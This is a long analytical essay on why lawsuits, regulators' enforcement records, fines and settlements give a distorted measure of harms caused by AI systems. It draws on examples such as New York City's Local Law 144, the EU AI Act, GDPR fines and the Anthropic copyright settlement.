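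Arbitration is private, so a customer can win a claim that never appears in a count of court cases. The number of such claims can be large. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement after customers filed about 75,000 of them over its devices.

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, from *disparate impact*, in which a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent. Claims under the Constitution's equal protection clause require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a model is opaque and nobody instructed it to discriminate. Some housing and employment statutes allow disparate-impact claims, which can proceed without proof of intent.

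Without intent, however, claimants need statistics, which Chien and colleagues describe as hard to get. The insurer Allstate settled a suit over allegedly discriminatory premiums in 2007, but it kept no record of its customers' race, so it could not identify the people the settlement was meant for. Mortgage applicants are better placed because US lenders have to report data on their lending. When applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023, they could cite research based on those data. A record of discrimination cases will therefore tend to over-represent industries with disclosure laws, even if discrimination is equally common in others.

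The defendant's state of mind matters outside discrimination law too. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment, require malice or recklessness. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) considers either unlikely to be provable in most cases of AI harm.

### Suing over something other than the injury

Claimants facing these barriers look for claims that avoid them. Yu and Hutson found that people harmed by what an AI system does often sue over an earlier step, such as how the company collected its data or advertised its product.

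Some claims require a person to prove much more than others. Someone who blames a model for a bad decision has to explain how the model works, show that it caused the loss, and usually show that the company was at fault. Someone who complains about data collection may only have to show that the company took the data without consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets individuals sue on that basis for sums fixed by the statute.

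Facial recognition can harm people by misidentifying them. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a system that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, with errors especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers. But 23 of the 25 court opinions on biometric technology that Yu and Hutson found involve privacy. A reader of those opinions could conclude that facial recognition mostly harms people by storing their facial data, when that may just be the easiest harm to sue over.

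A lawsuit in New Hampshire helps explain why disinformation has no category of its own in the court record. The League of Women Voters sued over automated phone calls that allegedly used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice. The obvious worry is that such calls deceive voters, but the League brought its case under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls, and Yu and Hutson count it as consumer protection.

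Investors' lawsuits can hide other people's injuries in the same way. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors over how they had run it and obtained a $237.5 million settlement. Sorted by type of claim, the case counts as harm to investors. Admati and Buchak cite Strauss's estimate that about one in six securities class actions from 2010 to 2015 arose from conduct whose most direct victims were not shareholders.

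Sorting cases by legal claim shows which laws people can use. To find out what harms led to the cases, a researcher would have to read the facts of each one and code the injury separately from the claim.

### Shareholders and other victims

Admati and Buchak tried to measure how much legal action depends on who is harmed. They identified 286 harms caused by companies and reported in the *New York Times* from 2008 to 2014, then checked whether legal action followed. It followed about 55% of the harms to customers or employees and about 90% of the harms to shareholders. Criminal cases were rarer, following about 5% and 15% respectively.

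This gap could arise because prosecutors and lawyers pay more attention to shareholders, or because the law gives shareholders more ways to sue. To find out which, the researchers compared victims of the same type of wrongdoing, such as fraud. The gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that most of it comes from differences in the remedies available. For example, accounting fraud, which typically hurts shareholders, is a crime, while false advertising, which typically hurts customers, generally leads only to civil claims.

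That test has limited power because each type of wrongdoing mostly has one type of victim. Every workplace-safety case in the data has employees as victims, for example, so those cases can't be used to compare employees with shareholders. Admati also still described the results as preliminary in an October 2024 lecture, *Whose Corporate Governance?*, and said the project was on hold.

Relying on newspaper stories causes another problem. A lawsuit can itself prompt a story, so both percentages are probably too high. Admati and Buchak expect the reliance on newspapers to make the gap look smaller than it is, because the many small harms to customers and workers never reach the paper. It could also make the gap look larger, because a death in a factory is news on its own, whereas accounting fraud may only become news once a regulator has acted.

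Spamann (2022), in *Discussion of Admati & Buchak, Which Corporate Victims Get Justice?*, also objected that a lawsuit is not the same as justice, and that the heaviest penalties have mostly followed harm to people other than shareholders, as with BP and Volkswagen. Spamann further argued that the study considers only harms the law could recognise, which may exclude the main problem by definition. The possible victims it leaves out include prisoners in private prisons and people affected by climate change. If this is right, the share of all corporate harms without legal consequences is higher than the 45% found for customers and employees.

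### The argument that law defines harm

A defender of legal records could reply that nothing is missing, because the law is the proper authority on what counts as harm. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People disagree about which setbacks count as harm, so a society needs some way to decide.
2. Legislatures and courts are the legitimate way to decide.
3. No standard outside legal procedure can show that a legal decision is wrong.
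4. Therefore the harms that the law has recognised are the correct standard, and other lists of harm have no authority against it.

Yu and Hutson began with a list of policy problems that included job losses from automation, but found few court cases about them. Some people regard these losses as a harm, while others see them as a normal result of progress. A researcher who counts them as AI harms is making a value judgment that voters have not approved.

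The second premise is plausible as a claim about what the state should compensate or punish. But legislators may refuse a remedy even when they know that people get hurt, because they want to protect free speech, help a young industry, or spare the courts many small claims. Section 230 is an example, since an immunity from lawsuits would be pointless if the conduct it covers never hurt anybody.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) supports the third premise. Laux and Ruschemeier ask how anyone could prove that a person supervising an AI system had trusted it too much, since that requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They argue that in legal proceedings no right decision exists independently of the procedure, because the only way to assess the outcome of one legal procedure is through another, such as an appeal.

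This is a good argument about whether a ruling is legally correct, and so about whether a violation occurred, but it does not extend to whether anyone was harmed. A doctor can establish that a patient died, and a bank statement can show that a customer lost money, without a court's help. The Supreme Court also separates the two questions. In TransUnion it held that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact", meaning that Congress cannot make someone injured just by giving them a right to sue. "Injury in fact" is also a legal test, which judges apply by looking at older law, but the test would make no sense if every breach of the law were automatically a harm.

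Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not justify using enforcement records to measure harm. If harm means whatever the law forbids, the right measure is the number of violations. A list of fines and judgments leaves out many of these, including violations that nobody reported, that went to arbitration, or that a regulator had no time to pursue.

Three kinds of cases test the argument further.

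Since November 2025, a New York rule has required makers of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to notice when users express suicidal thoughts, and to direct them to crisis services. If law defined harm, a chatbot's failure to respond to a suicidal user would have become harmful only that month, and legislators could not have cited earlier deaths as harms that justified the rule. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* notes that such laws cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not distress that emerges gradually.

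Chemical companies are an older example. Admati's lecture lists PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, under lawful but awful conduct. It cites reporting that manufacturers replaced some of them with barely tested substitutes that can be just as dangerous. A substitute can make people ill whether or not a regulator has banned it yet.

A harm that the law recognises late existed before the law recognised it. So even if the law eventually recognises every harm, the record of fines, lawsuits and regulators' decisions would be incomplete at any given time, and most incomplete for new technologies.

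Two groups of news publishers sued OpenAI in the same federal court in New York and got conflicting rulings. Both complained that the company had removed copyright information, such as authors' names, from articles it used to train its models. In November 2024, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the first suit, by Raw Story and AlterNet. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024), she reasoned that removing the information is not a concrete injury unless the company also distributes the articles.

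Judge Jed Rakoff reached the opposite conclusion in the second suit, by The Intercept. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), Rakoff accepted that the specific right was fairly new but found that courts had long recognised this kind of injury in copyright suits. If rulings determined what harm is, the same practice would have harmed one publisher and not the other because different judges heard their cases.

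ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reported that the appeals court had scheduled argument in the Raw Story case for March 18, 2026. An appeal can make the law consistent, but it cannot change what happened to the publishers in the meantime. Anyone compiling a dataset after the two rulings but before the appeal is decided has to code the same practice in two ways.

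**Harms that law helps to create.** The defender's argument is strongest for copyright, because nobody can infringe a copyright unless the law grants one, and legislators and judges decide what it covers. When music publishers sued Anthropic for training its models on song lyrics, one of their alleged losses was control over that use. Whether they are entitled to that control depends on copyright law, and no survey or medical examination could settle it.

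Even so, part of the harm does not depend on the law. If a model's songs replace a songwriter's and her income falls, she is worse off whether or not the training was lawful. If she loses no sales and would never have sold a licence, an infringement may have cost her little. The law determines whether she has been wronged, but not how much she has lost. The 135 opinions on intellectual property are therefore good evidence that AI has caused many disputes over rights, but much weaker evidence of how much people have lost.

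### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Legislators can build the same problem into the definition of an incident. Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- (a) a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
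- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

An investigator can establish (a), (b) or (d) without deciding whether anyone broke the law, but not (c), because in (c) the breach of law is itself the result that makes the incident serious.

Suppose a legislator wants to know whether EU discrimination law covers the harm done by hiring software, and checks court rulings against reports of serious incidents. Software that disadvantages older applicants without breaching any EU obligation will be missing from both the rulings and the reports under point (c). The two sources will seem to confirm each other, though neither could have revealed the gap.

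It can also be unclear whether point (c) applies until a court has ruled. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A developer that treats anything under 80% as unfair would consider this result unfair, but the employer may disagree because the numbers are so small. Neither view settles the matter, because EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Two companies with identical results could reasonably reach different conclusions about whether they had a serious incident.

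The circularity is only partial, however, because an infringement can exist before any authority rules on it. Reports under point (c) could therefore reveal violations that regulators have missed and help show how well regulators enforce existing law, but they cannot show whether the law covers the right harms. Reports under the other three points are more useful for that, because a death or a power cut counts even if everyone involved obeyed the law.

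## Regulators' limited capacity and changing priorities

Even when a law covers a harm and somebody reports it, a regulator has to decide whether to spend time on it. The number of cases it finishes depends on its staff and budget, and its choice of cases depends partly on its leaders' priorities, so the number and kind of cases can change even when the harm doesn't.

### The caseload cap

Suppose an agency has enough staff to finish 20 cases a year, and a complaint is *actionable* if the agency would win the case given enough time. The agency then records one case for each actionable complaint, up to 20 a year.

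| Actionable complaints in a year | Recorded cases | Share of complaints that become cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Once complaints exceed 20, the agency is working at its cap and its recorded count stays flat. Any further rise in complaints is offset by a fall in the share that enter the record, so a flat count is compatible with a tenfold rise in harm or a large fall. If the agency doubles its staff, its count can double with no change in harm.

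A cap on cases also makes the counts of unrelated harms depend on each other. Suppose the agency receives 50 complaints about hiring software and 50 about chatbots, and picks its 20 cases in proportion, ten of each. The next year, chatbot complaints triple to 150 while hiring complaints stay at 50. The agency now takes 15 chatbot cases and five hiring cases, half as many hiring cases as before.

Real agencies have softer limits, because staff can work faster or settle sooner. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) publishes unusually detailed figures. According to its *Worker Protection Metrics*, the office that enforces the city's worker protection laws had 13 investigators at the end of 2025. That year it received 2,494 complaints, opened 477 investigations and closed 471, or about 36 per investigator. It closed nearly as many investigations as it opened, as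 one would expect of an office at its limit, but an office with a steady supply of work and some time to spare could do the same.

Lack of staff does not explain the whole gap between complaints and investigations. A third of the complaints (829) came under a law for freelancers, and a separate service normally handles such complaints. Some complainants withdrew, and some complaints were added to an existing investigation.

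Most of the closed investigations did not lead to a sanction either. The office settled 105 and obtained a decision in one. It closed the other 365 administratively, which it does when a complainant stops responding, when the evidence is too weak, or when it merges several investigations. A researcher could therefore count 2,494 complaints, 477 investigations or one decision for the same office in the same year.

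### Fines under the same law

Data protection authorities in every EU country enforce the same law, the GDPR, so their records can be compared. In *Data Protection Day* (2025), the privacy campaign group noyb analysed the authorities' statistics for 2018 to 2023 and reported that on average 1.3% of cases ended in a fine. The share in Slovakia was 6.84%, more than 200 times the 0.03% in the Netherlands.

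Slovak complaints are unlikely to involve serious violations 200 times as often as Dutch ones. The authorities may count cases differently, and some prefer to warn a company or negotiate a fix. A ranking of countries by fines per case would therefore mostly reflect how their regulators work.

Some complaints are unfounded and others lead to a remedy without a fine, so the 98.7% of cases that ended without a fine were not all violations that went unaddressed. noyb is also an interested party, since it brings many of the complaints itself and argues that the authorities are too lenient.

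According to noyb, the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, so money is evidently not the only limit. noyb blames a lack of political will, but the authority may also have spent the money on work that seldom ends in a fine, such as advice. Under either explanation, staffing limits how many fines an agency can issue, but the agency may choose to issue far fewer.

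The law firm DLA Piper's annual survey, *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026), found that organisations in the EU reported 22% more data breaches in 2025 than the year before, while total fines stayed at roughly €1.2 billion. This looks like the effect of a limit on regulators' capacity, but it is weak evidence because a few very large fines can dominate the total, and many of the fines in any year concern conduct from several years earlier.

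### How agencies choose cases

An agency that cannot take every case has to choose, and it does not necessarily choose the cases with the most serious harm. The New York figures indicate how much the treatment of complaints can vary within a single office.

| Law | Complaints, 2025 | Investigations opened | Settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected time off (sick leave and similar) | 525 | 305 | 78 |
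| Fair workweek (predictable schedules) | 264 | 96 | 29 |
| Delivery workers' pay and conditions | 734 | 66 | 3 |

Delivery workers complained most, but the office reached 26 times as many settlements about time off as about delivery work. Someone who looked only at settlements would wrongly conclude that time off drew more complaints. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since a few app companies employ most delivery workers and one investigation can cover hundreds of complaints, whereas each sick-leave complaint may concern a different employer. Even then, the number of settlements would be a bad guide to how many workers have a problem.

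Many agencies wait for somebody to complain, which favours organised complainants. The campaign group noyb traces €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023 to its own litigation. If that is right, almost 40% of the total reflects one group's priorities.

An agency that has to justify its budget by its number of cases has a reason to prefer quick ones, such as those about unlawful cookie banners. With 1,000 hours of staff time, it could finish 50 cases that take 20 hours each, or two that take 500. Proving that a credit-scoring model discriminates takes much more work than proving that a cookie banner is unlawful, since anyone can see the banner by opening the website.

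The effect can be enormous when a violation takes almost no effort to prove. noyb complains that Spain's data protection authority issued only 378 fines in 2022, while Spanish drivers received 3.7 million speeding tickets, not counting the Basque Country and Catalonia. The gap may be a sign of weak privacy enforcement, as noyb argues, but a camera can also prove speeding in an instant. The totals therefore don't show that speeding does nearly 10,000 times as much harm as privacy violations.

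Fining a well-known company can be a sensible use of a regulator's small budget, because other companies notice. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said that fines against other organisations would influence their own company's compliance. But choosing targets this way makes large companies look worse in the record of fines than small ones with the same faults.

The number of cases an agency brings depends partly on its legal powers. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can sue a company for deceiving consumers, but to challenge a practice as unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, it must first write a rule, which takes a long time. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a bill introduced on November 12 that would let the agency act faster. If the bill passes, cases over unfair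 practices will probably rise, even if companies treat their customers the same as before.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws written specifically for AI in hiring, so a count of AI cases could easily draw on it. It applies when an employer in the city relies heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the employer's three main duties, which are to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

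In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff first tested whether complaints reached DCWP by calling 311, the city's general hotline, to report problems with hiring tools. DCWP never received 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the test calls were also not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

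These callers knew about the law and were looking for the right office. Ordinary applicants would first have to learn that software had influenced their rejection. The extremely low number of complaints to DCWP is therefore unsurprising and is not good evidence that employers complied.

The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies that DCWP had already examined. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results.

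| Reviewer of the same 32 companies | Instances of non-compliance found |
|---|---|
| DCWP | 1 |
| State Comptroller | At least 17 (potential) |

If all 17 were real violations and included the one that DCWP had found, the agency found at most about 6% of the violations at these companies. Nobody has confirmed the 17, so this upper limit holds only if the Comptroller's reading of the law is right. The 17 are also instances, not companies, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

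Part of the difference came from expertise. According to DLA Piper, the agency's staff had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither. More investigators would not have helped much if they had read the audits in the same way. An agency's capacity therefore includes the skill to recognise a violation, and a lack of that skill may be a bigger problem for AI than for unpaid sick leave.

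The 32 companies in the sample came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published bias audits. Employers that ignored the law, or decided that it didn't cover their tools, published no audit and could not be on the lists. The review compares two readings of the same documents, and its results cannot be generalized to all employers in the city.

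DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The reply is weak, because an agency that loses most complaints and overlooks most faults would see little evidence of non-compliance whether it was common or rare. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so few, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

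Even the Comptroller's staff checked only whether companies had done the audits and published them properly, not whether their tools discriminated. Local Law 144 requires employers to test a tool for bias, publish the results and notify candidates, but none of these duties requires the tool to pass the test. Suppose a tool recommends 20% of white applicants and 10% of equally qualified Black applicants. An employer that tests the tool, publishes those numbers and notifies candidates has met all three duties, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. Another employer could use a fair tool and still violate Local Law 144 by forgetting to post the results.

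Even if DCWP caught every employer that broke the law, its record would therefore not show how much hiring tools discriminate.

### Targeted and random inspections

Regulators are right to choose their cases unevenly, despite complaints about it, because an agency that can carry out only 20 inspections should direct them at the worst offenders.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on factory pollution in India that supports this. An environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate at one group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

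Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator picks plants to inspect, using the experiment to estimate its main parameters. They found that the regulator heavily concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half of all plants received less than one. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

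That threefold figure comes from the model, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants, so it depends on the model's assumptions. The finding that random visits caught fewer extreme violators rests on more direct evidence. Discretion worked even though the researchers judged the regulator's information about pollution to be poor. They concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

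Targeting inspections helps regulators cut pollution, but it also makes the results a misleading measure of pollution. For example, 50 of 1,000 companies that use hiring software might discriminate badly, while the regulator can inspect only 100 companies.

| How the regulator picks the 100 companies | Serious offenders found | Number of offenders a naive reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 5 | About 50 |
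| By tips and judgment | 20 | 200 |

The targeted inspections catch four times as many offenders as the random ones, but anyone who takes their 20% hit rate as typical will overestimate the share of companies that discriminate fourfold. If better tips let the regulator find 40 offenders the next year, the number recorded will double even though the same 50 companies are still discriminating. The random inspections give a roughly accurate estimate of the true share but miss about 45 of the 50 offenders.

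It is unclear how well the Indian result carries over to AI. A pollution inspector can see smoke and often has readings from earlier visits. A biased ranking of job applications looks the same from outside as a fair one, so a regulator's guesses about which AI companies to inspect may be worse. Discretion would then catch fewer of the worst offenders, but inspections would still not be random, because the regulator would choose companies based on complaints, news stories or whatever other information it had.

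### When priorities change

An agency's priorities can also change after it has decided a case. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC alleged that subscribers could use the tool to generate false online reviews. Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering any AI service that generates customer reviews.

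In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and consider changing those that burden AI innovation too heavily. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the Rytr order was the first the agency set aside, on December 22. Announcing the 2–0 vote, the FTC said that the facts alleged in the complaint did not support a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

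The FTC reassessed Rytr under new leadership and new instructions from the White House, without announcing any new facts. A dataset of AI violations compiled in early 2025 would have included Rytr, but someone compiling one in 2026 would have good reason to leave it out.

Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, defended the reversal by arguing that the law does not allow the agency to condemn a service just because somebody could misuse it. Removing the 2024 order corrected an error in the record if he is right, but erased a real violation if the original reading was right. No court decided which reading was correct, because Rytr agreed to both the order and its removal. Measuring the harm would require knowing how many shoppers the fake reviews misled, which is also still unknown.

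Changes in priorities affect whole categories of cases as well as single ones. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes how the agency had begun to apply existing civil rights law to hiring technology. She warns that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protection, which matters most for biased hiring tools because it requires no proof of intent.

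The US Justice Department has obtained a settlement over an employer's AI-generated job advertisements. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Obtains Settlement Based on AI-Generated Job Advertisements* connects the case to another of the administration's priorities, "anti-American bias", which means favouring foreign workers over Americans. If both policies continue, federal cases on AI in hiring will shift from race and sex towards nationality. Applicants can still sue on their own, so the shift will be largest in counts of government actions.

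New York City has moved in the other direction. Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under President Biden, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. According to WilmerHale, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the agency's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division has improved its ability to run complex, data-driven investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the City Council has banned personalised pricing, in which a company sets a customer's price using their personal data.

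DCWP does not have to wait for complaints to act. In a February press release, it announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and compliance notices to more than 270 of them (DCWP, 2026). A compliance notice is not a sanction, so a count of sanctions would miss this work unless it led to cases later.

If Local Law 144 cases now become common, the obvious explanation will be the new commissioner and the larger staff. The increase would be good for applicants, but it would not mean that hiring software had become more biased. Someone who compared federal with city records might wrongly conclude that AI harms had shifted from the rest of the country to New York, because an official had moved from federal to city government and brought his approach with him.

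### AI enforcement in late 2026

Europe's enforcement record has barely begun, since the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, only on August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

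The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to get their models under control. He warned that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI labs as the first test of the new powers.

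A request for information, a public warning and a threat of recall show regulatory activity, but none is an enforcement outcome. A dataset of fines and orders would therefore omit everything the Commission did with its new powers in these months unless a case reached a decision.

The Commission could not fine model providers under these rules before August 2026, however much harm their models did. Any fines after that date will appear as a rise from zero, but that rise will reflect the start of the Commission's powers. Later comparisons will have a similar problem while the evaluation unit is growing, since a team of 100 could finish more cases than a team of 36 even if the models had become safer.

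The early cases may also be a poor sample of the industry. The Commission has been in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers, after incidents that made the news. Starting with them is probably reasonable for a small team, because their models have so many users. But if the first decisions concern only those two companies, they would not show that the developers nobody has investigated are safer.

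## What the size of a fine or settlement reflects

A count of cases gives a €500 fine the same weight as a $1.5 billion settlement. Adding up the money avoids this, and courts and regulators often demand more from companies that do more harm. But the amount also depends on the company's revenue, the wording of the law, each side's odds at trial and how much the company can pay.

### A ranking by money

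*Tech companies hit by $3.5B AI-related fines* (2026), a tally by the privacy software company Surfshark, is one such ranking. It covers ten cases since 2022.

| Company | Amount | Conduct, as Surfshark describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Training AI on pirated books |
| Meta | $1.4 billion | Collecting biometric data for facial recognition without consent |
| Google | $291 million | Training AI on media content without authorisation |
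| Apple | $250 million | Overpromising what its AI could do |
| Clearview AI (four fines) | $105 million | Scraping facial images from the internet |
| Amazon | $25 million | Keeping children's voice recordings to train Alexa |
| OpenAI | $17 million (later annulled) | Training ChatGPT on personal data without a legal basis |

Better sources confirm the two largest amounts, which make up 81% of the total. A federal judge gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. The Texas Attorney General announced the settlement that Meta is paying the state over five years.

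Nine of the ten cases on this list concern how companies collect data, and none concerns discrimination, injury or death. A reader who took the list as a ranking of harms would conclude that AI does nearly all its damage through data collection. Surfshark includes only major technology companies and measurable penalties, so a settlement with confidential terms cannot appear, however serious the injury.

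Discrimination cases that do end in a payment can involve far smaller sums. *The High Cost of Non-Compliance* (Anand, 2024) describes a $365,000 settlement by the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software had automatically rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Anthropic's settlement is about 4,100 times as large, mostly because it covers 482,460 books. But Anthropic is also paying more per book (about $3,100) than iTutorGroup paid per rejected applicant (at most about $1,800). If these amounts measured harm, downloading a pirated copy of someone's book would be more harmful than refusing them a job because of their age.

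The ranking also depends on what counts as an AI case. In 2022, China fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion, partly for collecting too much facial recognition data. This is the largest penalty on Anand's list, but Surfshark's list leaves it out, though it would have ranked third there and raised the total by a third.

Some interventions add nothing to a total of fines and settlements because no money changes hands. In 2024, Ireland's data protection authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026).

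### Ceilings, discounts and gains

Laws usually set a maximum fine, which often depends on the company's size. Under the EU's AI Act, the heaviest fines can reach 7% of annual worldwide turnover. For the same violation, a company with a turnover of €100 billion could pay up to €7 billion, while one with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million. This makes sense as a deterrent, because a fine that would ruin a small company might have little effect on a large one. But the largest fines will tend to go to the largest companies, even if smaller ones do as much harm.

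Legal limits on fines also weaken the link between the size of a fine and the harm done. The GDPR caps fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Italy, France and Greece each fined Clearview AI €20 million for scraping facial images, although Italy has more than five times as many people as Greece. Britain's data protection regulator fined the company CRDNN £500,000 for making over 19 million unsolicited marketing calls in four months. This was the legal maximum, so more calls would not have raised the fine.

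Regulators also reduce fines for companies that cooperate. Anand contrasts CRDNN with Royal Mail, which sent marketing emails to customers who had opted out. Royal Mail reported itself, agreed to a full audit and paid only about €23,000. Rewarding companies for coming forward is probably good policy, but self-reporting doesn't make the emails any less annoying to the people who received them.

Some penalties aim to take away what the company gained, which can be far more or less than what its victims lost. A company might save €100,000 by skipping a safety test and cause injuries that cost millions. Another might earn millions from scraped photographs while harming each person in them very little.

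### Statutory damages

Under US copyright law, the amount a defendant pays can differ greatly from the copyright owner's loss, because owners can claim *statutory damages*, a sum per work within a range fixed by law, instead of proving what they lost. The table applies several possible sums to the 482,460 books in the Anthropic case. Most of the figures come from the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) by the authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser.

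| Basis | Per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A low award that the judge thought possible | $10 | $4.8 million |
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum, also the most common award | $750 | $362 million |
| The settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Legal maximum | $150,000 | $72 billion |

The authors' losses are the same in every row, but the highest total is 15,000 times the lowest. The judge mentioned such low awards because Anthropic could lawfully have bought second-hand copies for about a dollar each and scanned them. Some authors objected that they had lost more than the settlement paid, and they may be right, since it pays the same sum for a bestseller as for a book that is out of print.

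The settlement is also weak evidence of harm from AI training. The court had ruled that training on books Anthropic bought and scanned was fair use, which needs no permission. Anthropic also stated in the settlement that the pirated files were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The authors gave up claims over how the company had acquired and copied the books, and kept any claims over what its models produce. Surfshark and the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) nevertheless describe the settlement as a penalty for training on pirated books.

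### A study of GDPR fines

If fines tracked harm, violations that tend to do more damage would bring larger fines. Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020) offer an early test in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*. They analysed 294 decisions from the first years of the GDPR, when most fines were between about €400 and €163,000. They expected security failures to bring especially heavy fines because data breaches can be costly.

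Fines were somewhat higher when a company had broken the article on data security, and the difference was statistically significant. The articles a company had broken explained about 14% of the variation in fines, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding the year, the country and the company's sector raised this to 51%. The sector made no significant difference, so nearly all the increase came from the year and the country.

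This doesn't prove that authorities ignored harm, because the article a company broke is a crude measure of the damage it did. The analysis did not include the number of people affected, for example. The sample also contains many Spanish decisions and probably too few German ones, and it predates the largest GDPR fines. Still, it would be risky to compare fines from different countries or years as if they were on one scale.

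### Why an ideal fine would not equal the harm

Even a regulator with no legal limits, whose only aim was to deter violations, would not set each fine equal to the harm. Economists' standard formula is

optimal fine = harm ÷ probability of catching the violation

Suppose a violation does €1 million of harm and the regulator catches one in ten such violations. If the fine is €1 million, a company's expected cost is €100,000, so it profits from breaking the law whenever it gains more than that. A fine of €10 million raises the expected cost to €1 million, so the company profits only if it gains more than the harm it causes.

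If a violation does €1 million of harm and the regulator catches such violations one time in ten, the ideal fine is €10 million, or ten times the harm. For an equally harmful violation that the regulator catches half the time, the ideal fine is only €2 million. Ranking harms by their ideal fines would therefore exaggerate the ones that are easy to hide.

The total of such fines would be more useful than any single one. Ten violations like the first do €10 million of harm, and the regulator on average catches one and fines the violator €10 million. The fines would therefore add up to the total harm, including the harm from violations that nobody caught. But the regulator can set these fines only if it already knows what share of violations it catches. If it thinks it catches one in five when it really catches one in ten, its fines will add up to half the harm, and nobody could discover the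 mistake from the fines alone.

### Settlements and trials

Most disputes settle, and the amount depends on what both sides expect would happen at trial. Suppose a claimant would receive $1 million if she won, and a trial would cost each side $100,000.

| Her chance of winning, as both sides see it | Least she would accept | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
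| 50% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
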